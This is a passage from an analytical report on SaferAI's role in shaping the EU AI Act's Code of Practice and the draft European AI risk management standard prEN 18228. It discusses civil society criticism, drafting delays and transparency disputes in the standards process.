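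Cost is a weaker objection, at least to risk modelling. SaferAI's spending on its ransomware exercise would be trivial for a company training models of this size. SaferAI had more trouble finding willing experts, and requiring every developer to model several risks at once could make the shortage of experts worse.

Shortly before the Code came out, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, according to Papadatos. They did not get it, even when the 2026 amendment delayed other parts of the Act.

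Some civil society groups made the opposite objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in its comments on the first draft (CDT (2024)) that the list of systemic risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. The drafters then moved further in that direction. The first draft had treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. In the final text, companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents. Discrimination is now only one of the examples they must consider when looking for further risks.

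The legal case for the shorter list is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But CDT's point about likelihood is a fair challenge to SaferAI's priorities. SaferAI could reply that unclear likelihoods are a reason to estimate them. However, its estimates so far mostly cover cyberattacks, and its methods suit discrimination poorly, so a code built around those methods would probably give rights less attention.

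The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in three of the working groups, said that the third draft moved further from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights (CAIDP). The final safety chapter supports this criticism, at least on what companies must publish. Under the first draft, companies would have published their frameworks and reports with sensitive parts removed. Under the final text, they publish summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Papadatos did not mention this condition when he praised the Code for requiring public summaries.

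### What has happened since

In August 2025 Campos guessed that companies would have to meet about 75% of the commitments, perhaps more, by mid-2026. He was less sure about security, since protecting a model from a company's own employees is a very large task. He also said, incorrectly, that enforcement against new models had already started. It could begin only in August 2026, just after the mid-2026 date in his guess.

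Campos's figure was formally too low, because a signatory that released a new model with systemic risk after August 2025 was supposed to follow all ten commitments. But he was predicting how much the AI Office would insist on, and outsiders can't easily check that because the full reports go to the AI Office. A published summary needs to give only a high-level description of the results, so it may not show how thoroughly a company modelled its risks.

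The public record mostly shows who has agreed to take part. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and two of the best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce is a sign that they take the Code seriously, but it is little evidence of how many commitments they meet, so Campos's 75% remains a guess. The AI Office could test that figure without naming any company, for example by publishing the share of reports that contain a usable risk model.

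The AI Office's ability to judge such things depends partly on its staff. The chairs of the safety chapter thought its people were excellent but too few, and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The office also hires outside experts, and SaferAI belongs to a consortium contracted to advise it on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

This contract may give SaferAI more influence over the Code's effect than its comments on the drafts did. The Code does not specify what counts as a state-of-the-art risk model, and the AI Office will need advice on that for some of the gravest risks. SaferAI develops such models, rates AI companies, and has advised at least one of them. The AI Office therefore has good reason to get a second opinion on whether a company should use methods like SaferAI's.

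## The European risk management standard and SaferAI's part in drafting it

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, three years before the AI Act became law. The committee keeps its drafts confidential until a late stage, so outsiders know much less about how it wrote prEN 18228 than about how the chairs wrote the Code.

### How JTC 21 makes a standard

Most experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as France's AFNOR, and attend meetings as part of its delegation. SaferAI's representatives attended the November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen this way, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with one of JTC 21's task groups. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting. Four European organisations, for consumers, trade unions, small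 businesses and the environment, send their own representatives to the committee.

A project team in one of five working groups writes each draft. Other experts send comments, and the working group discusses them until it reaches consensus, which can take a long time. A draft on trustworthy AI drew more than 2,000 comments, and according to ETUC's February 2025 edition, the experts met every week to deal with them.

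Commission officials attend as observers. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that these officials explain the AI Act to the experts but do not draft or vote. The Commission also assesses the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. Late that year the Commission said that, before the public enquiry, it would assess every standard it had requested.

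During the enquiry, national bodies make the draft available, accept comments from anyone in their country, and vote. Normally JTC 21 then revises the text and the national bodies hold a second, formal vote. Thirty-four countries take part, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye.

The Commission then checks the finished standard against the AI Act and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Citation creates the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after that.

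### What Gealy can decide

Gealy's title in JTC 21 is co-project leader, though Z/Yen's podcast interview page, *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), describes him as co-editor of the standard. Both titles are probably for the same job. Someone in that role on a standards committee usually plans the work, proposes wording and writes the agreed changes into the text.

This gives Gealy some influence, because whoever first drafts a clause decides what others have to argue against. But he shares the post, and the working group has to agree to what he writes. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs that group. National bodies then decide whether the draft becomes a standard, and the Commission decides whether it has legal effect. So Gealy could not have put a limit on acceptable risk into the draft by himself, and the lack of one is weak evidence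 of what he wanted.

### What the draft asks of providers

The version that went to enquiry is 71 pages long and dated May 2026. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a sales listing that includes an extract, the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can affect people in one of these ways.

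The draft does not cover risks to the provider's own business. This distinction was part of the reason the Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as sufficient for the AI Act's rules on quality management. That standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

The table follows the draft's main steps through an invented example, a program that ranks job applicants.

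| Step | What the provider of the program might do |
|---|---|
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | Decide how often the program may rank a woman below an equally qualified man because of her sex |
| Identify hazards | Notice that the training data come from companies that mostly hired men |
| Estimate the risk | Work out how often this would lower a woman's rank, and how serious the effect would be |
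| Evaluate the risk | Compare the estimate with the criteria |
| Control the risk | Retrain the program on better data and test it again |
| Evaluate what remains | Judge the remaining risk by itself and together with the program's other risks |
| Monitor | Collect results and complaints after the sale, and act on them |

Under the draft, this discrimination would count as harm even if the applicant never found out. The provider is also expected to consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the program to decide whom to dismiss.

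The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify any acceptable levels itself. The wording is almost the same as in ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, from which the draft also takes a definition.

The draft would limit providers' freedom to set their own risk criteria, at least on paper. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted "based on the current values of society", and has annexes on the evidence behind the criteria and on setting them for fundamental rights. It also notes that consulting stakeholders is useful when defining the criteria. A provider with a very lax criterion would therefore have to defend it as something society accepts. But the definition is vague enough that two providers of similar hiring programs could reach quite different limits and both defend them.

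The draft falls short of SaferAI's position that regulators should set such limits. It is much closer to SaferAI's interim arrangement, in which companies set and justify their own limits. In one respect it is closer than the Code is, because it calls for criteria about risk itself rather than about what a model can do. But it does not require a numerical measure of severity, so a provider could presumably use labels such as "serious".

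JTC 21 probably should not fill this gap. No single limit could suit both hiring software and a medical device, and SaferAI has in mind a democratic process, whereas JTC 21 is a private committee with confidential drafts. The Commission may still have doubts about leaving the choice to providers, because under its checklist for assessing standards, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission assessed prEN 18228 before the enquiry, as planned, it could have raised this then.

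The draft is less favourable to new methods than the Code is. Unlike the Code, it uses "state of the art" to mean practice that is "currently and generally accepted" as good, which need not include the latest research. prEN 18228 would therefore do little to support a better way of estimating risk until it was widely accepted.

More importantly for SaferAI, JTC 21 wrote the draft to support Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, rather than to address the frontier models that worry SaferAI most. The developer of a frontier model does not have to follow the draft for the model itself. It would affect the developer directly only if the developer also sold a high-risk system, and indirectly if customers building such systems asked about the model's risks.

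The draft's method would also need changes to suit frontier models. A provider starts from the system's intended purpose and then considers foreseeable misuse. This works for a hiring program, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the disasters SaferAI is concerned about, such as loss of control, have little to do with why a customer bought the model.

### Delays and the October 2025 decision

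The draft was due to go to enquiry on 12 February 2025, according to iTeh Standards. Enquiry began on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months late.

Renaud di Francesco, who chaired the task group responsible for the risk management standard, died at the end of 2024. In February 2025 the working group still expected to send a committee draft to a vote shortly. In December it was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text, and was still clarifying which organisations the standard applied to. It had also set aside material for a catalogue of risks in order to finish sooner, and planned to start a separate project on the catalogue in 2026. Commission officials blamed the delays across JTC 21 largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

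To speed up the work, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to have a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. The boards also allowed standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. In that case, JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) does not identify the six drafts, so it is unclear whether prEN 18228 was among them.

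Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the decision unprecedented and reported strong opposition from specialists working on the standards. Critics thought the decision broke the standards bodies' own rules. CEN-CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said it had consulted the organisations for consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. It also said the working groups would see each of the six drafts before the enquiry, which would still be open to everyone.

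This answers part of the complaint about the small drafting group, but does less for people outside JTC 21, whose main chance to comment on a full draft is the enquiry. If JTC 21 leaves their comments for the next edition, someone who finds a serious gap in prEN 18228 cannot get it fixed before companies start relying on the standard. That would give the people who write the draft before the enquiry, including Gealy, more influence than usual.

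The boards wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026, but prEN 18228 now looks unlikely to meet that date. iTeh Standards lists its publication date as 30 March 2027, and it was still at the enquiry stage in June 2026. JTC 21's enquiry on ISO/IEC 42001 ran for twelve weeks, and an enquiry of the same length on prEN 18228 would have closed at the end of July.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives some idea of how long the rest might take. Its enquiry was due to close on 22 January 2026, and the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. If prEN 18228 moves at the same speed, the Commission would cite it around the end of April 2027, about seven months before the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply. A negative vote or an unfavourable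 assessment could easily cause a delay that long.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a report in January 2025 on how large technology companies influence AI standards. In July it complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to keep AI standard-setting open and accountable. It described the process as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

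The Commission replied that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part because they have much of the necessary expertise and are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the claim that companies dominate, but it is not very strong. Only members can see the full results, and the independent experts may include consultants who work for companies. A count of experts also does not show who has time to draft and attend the meetings.

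Lack of time and money makes it hard for civil society groups to take part in standards work. On average, the EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for work on all standards, not only those on AI. The Commission says that EU funding mostly covers these organisations' costs, but accepts that long procedures, the expense of taking part and a lack of specialist skills still hold them back. Other groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part. SaferAI has an advantage over many nonprofits because it employs someone to work on standards.

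On secrecy, the Commission argued that a draft standard is not yet part of EU law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that have legal effects, but the Commission says this right does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The European Ombudsman replied in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

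The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would keep AI companies out. That is a good reason not to copy the ban, but a poor reason to hide experts' affiliations, since publishing them would exclude nobody. The Commission was also concerned that disclosure might harm the business of CEN and CENELEC's members, who sell standards. This could justify keeping draft texts private, but it is hard to see how a list of experts and their employers would reduce sales.

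CEN-CENELEC said it had done more to inform the public about AI than is usual for other standards, through a website, a newsletter and a task group on inclusiveness. It also said JTC 21 had the widest participation of any European work on AI standards.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration because the Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

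The secrecy also makes it very hard to tell what SaferAI has achieved in JTC 21. Anyone can compare the published drafts of the Code and see when a requirement was added or removed. For prEN 18228, the enquiry draft is on sale, but earlier versions and comments are confidential. The code of conduct also bars participants from attributing statements to others without their consent. Gealy may have written important parts of the draft, argued unsuccessfully for stricter limits, or mostly recorded what others agreed.

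SaferAI could probably publish its own proposals, because CEN-CENELEC's copyright rules let contributors keep using their own material if this does not harm the joint work. Publishing them would show what SaferAI asked for, but not whether other experts had asked for the same thing. As with the Code, the draft's resemblance to SaferAI's framework is weak evidence of SaferAI's influence, since much of the draft follows older product safety standards.

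### Gealy's international work

Gealy also works for the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, where he edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a technical specification on benchmarking and red-teaming advanced language models. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, as an attacker would. The specification is closer to SaferAI's main concern than prEN 18228 is. A key risk indicator means little if two companies can run the same test differently and get different scores. A technical specification has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO often uses one while methods are still developing.

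Gealy also leads a preliminary project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen. ISO uses preliminary projects for subjects that are not ready for formal drafting, so this one may never produce a standard. If it does, JTC 21 could consider adopting it in Europe, as it has proposed for ISO/IEC 42001. But ISO/IEC 42001 did not satisfy the Commission, which suggests that a standard from Gealy's project could give developers of frontier models a presumption of conformity only if it closely fit the AI Act's idea of risk.
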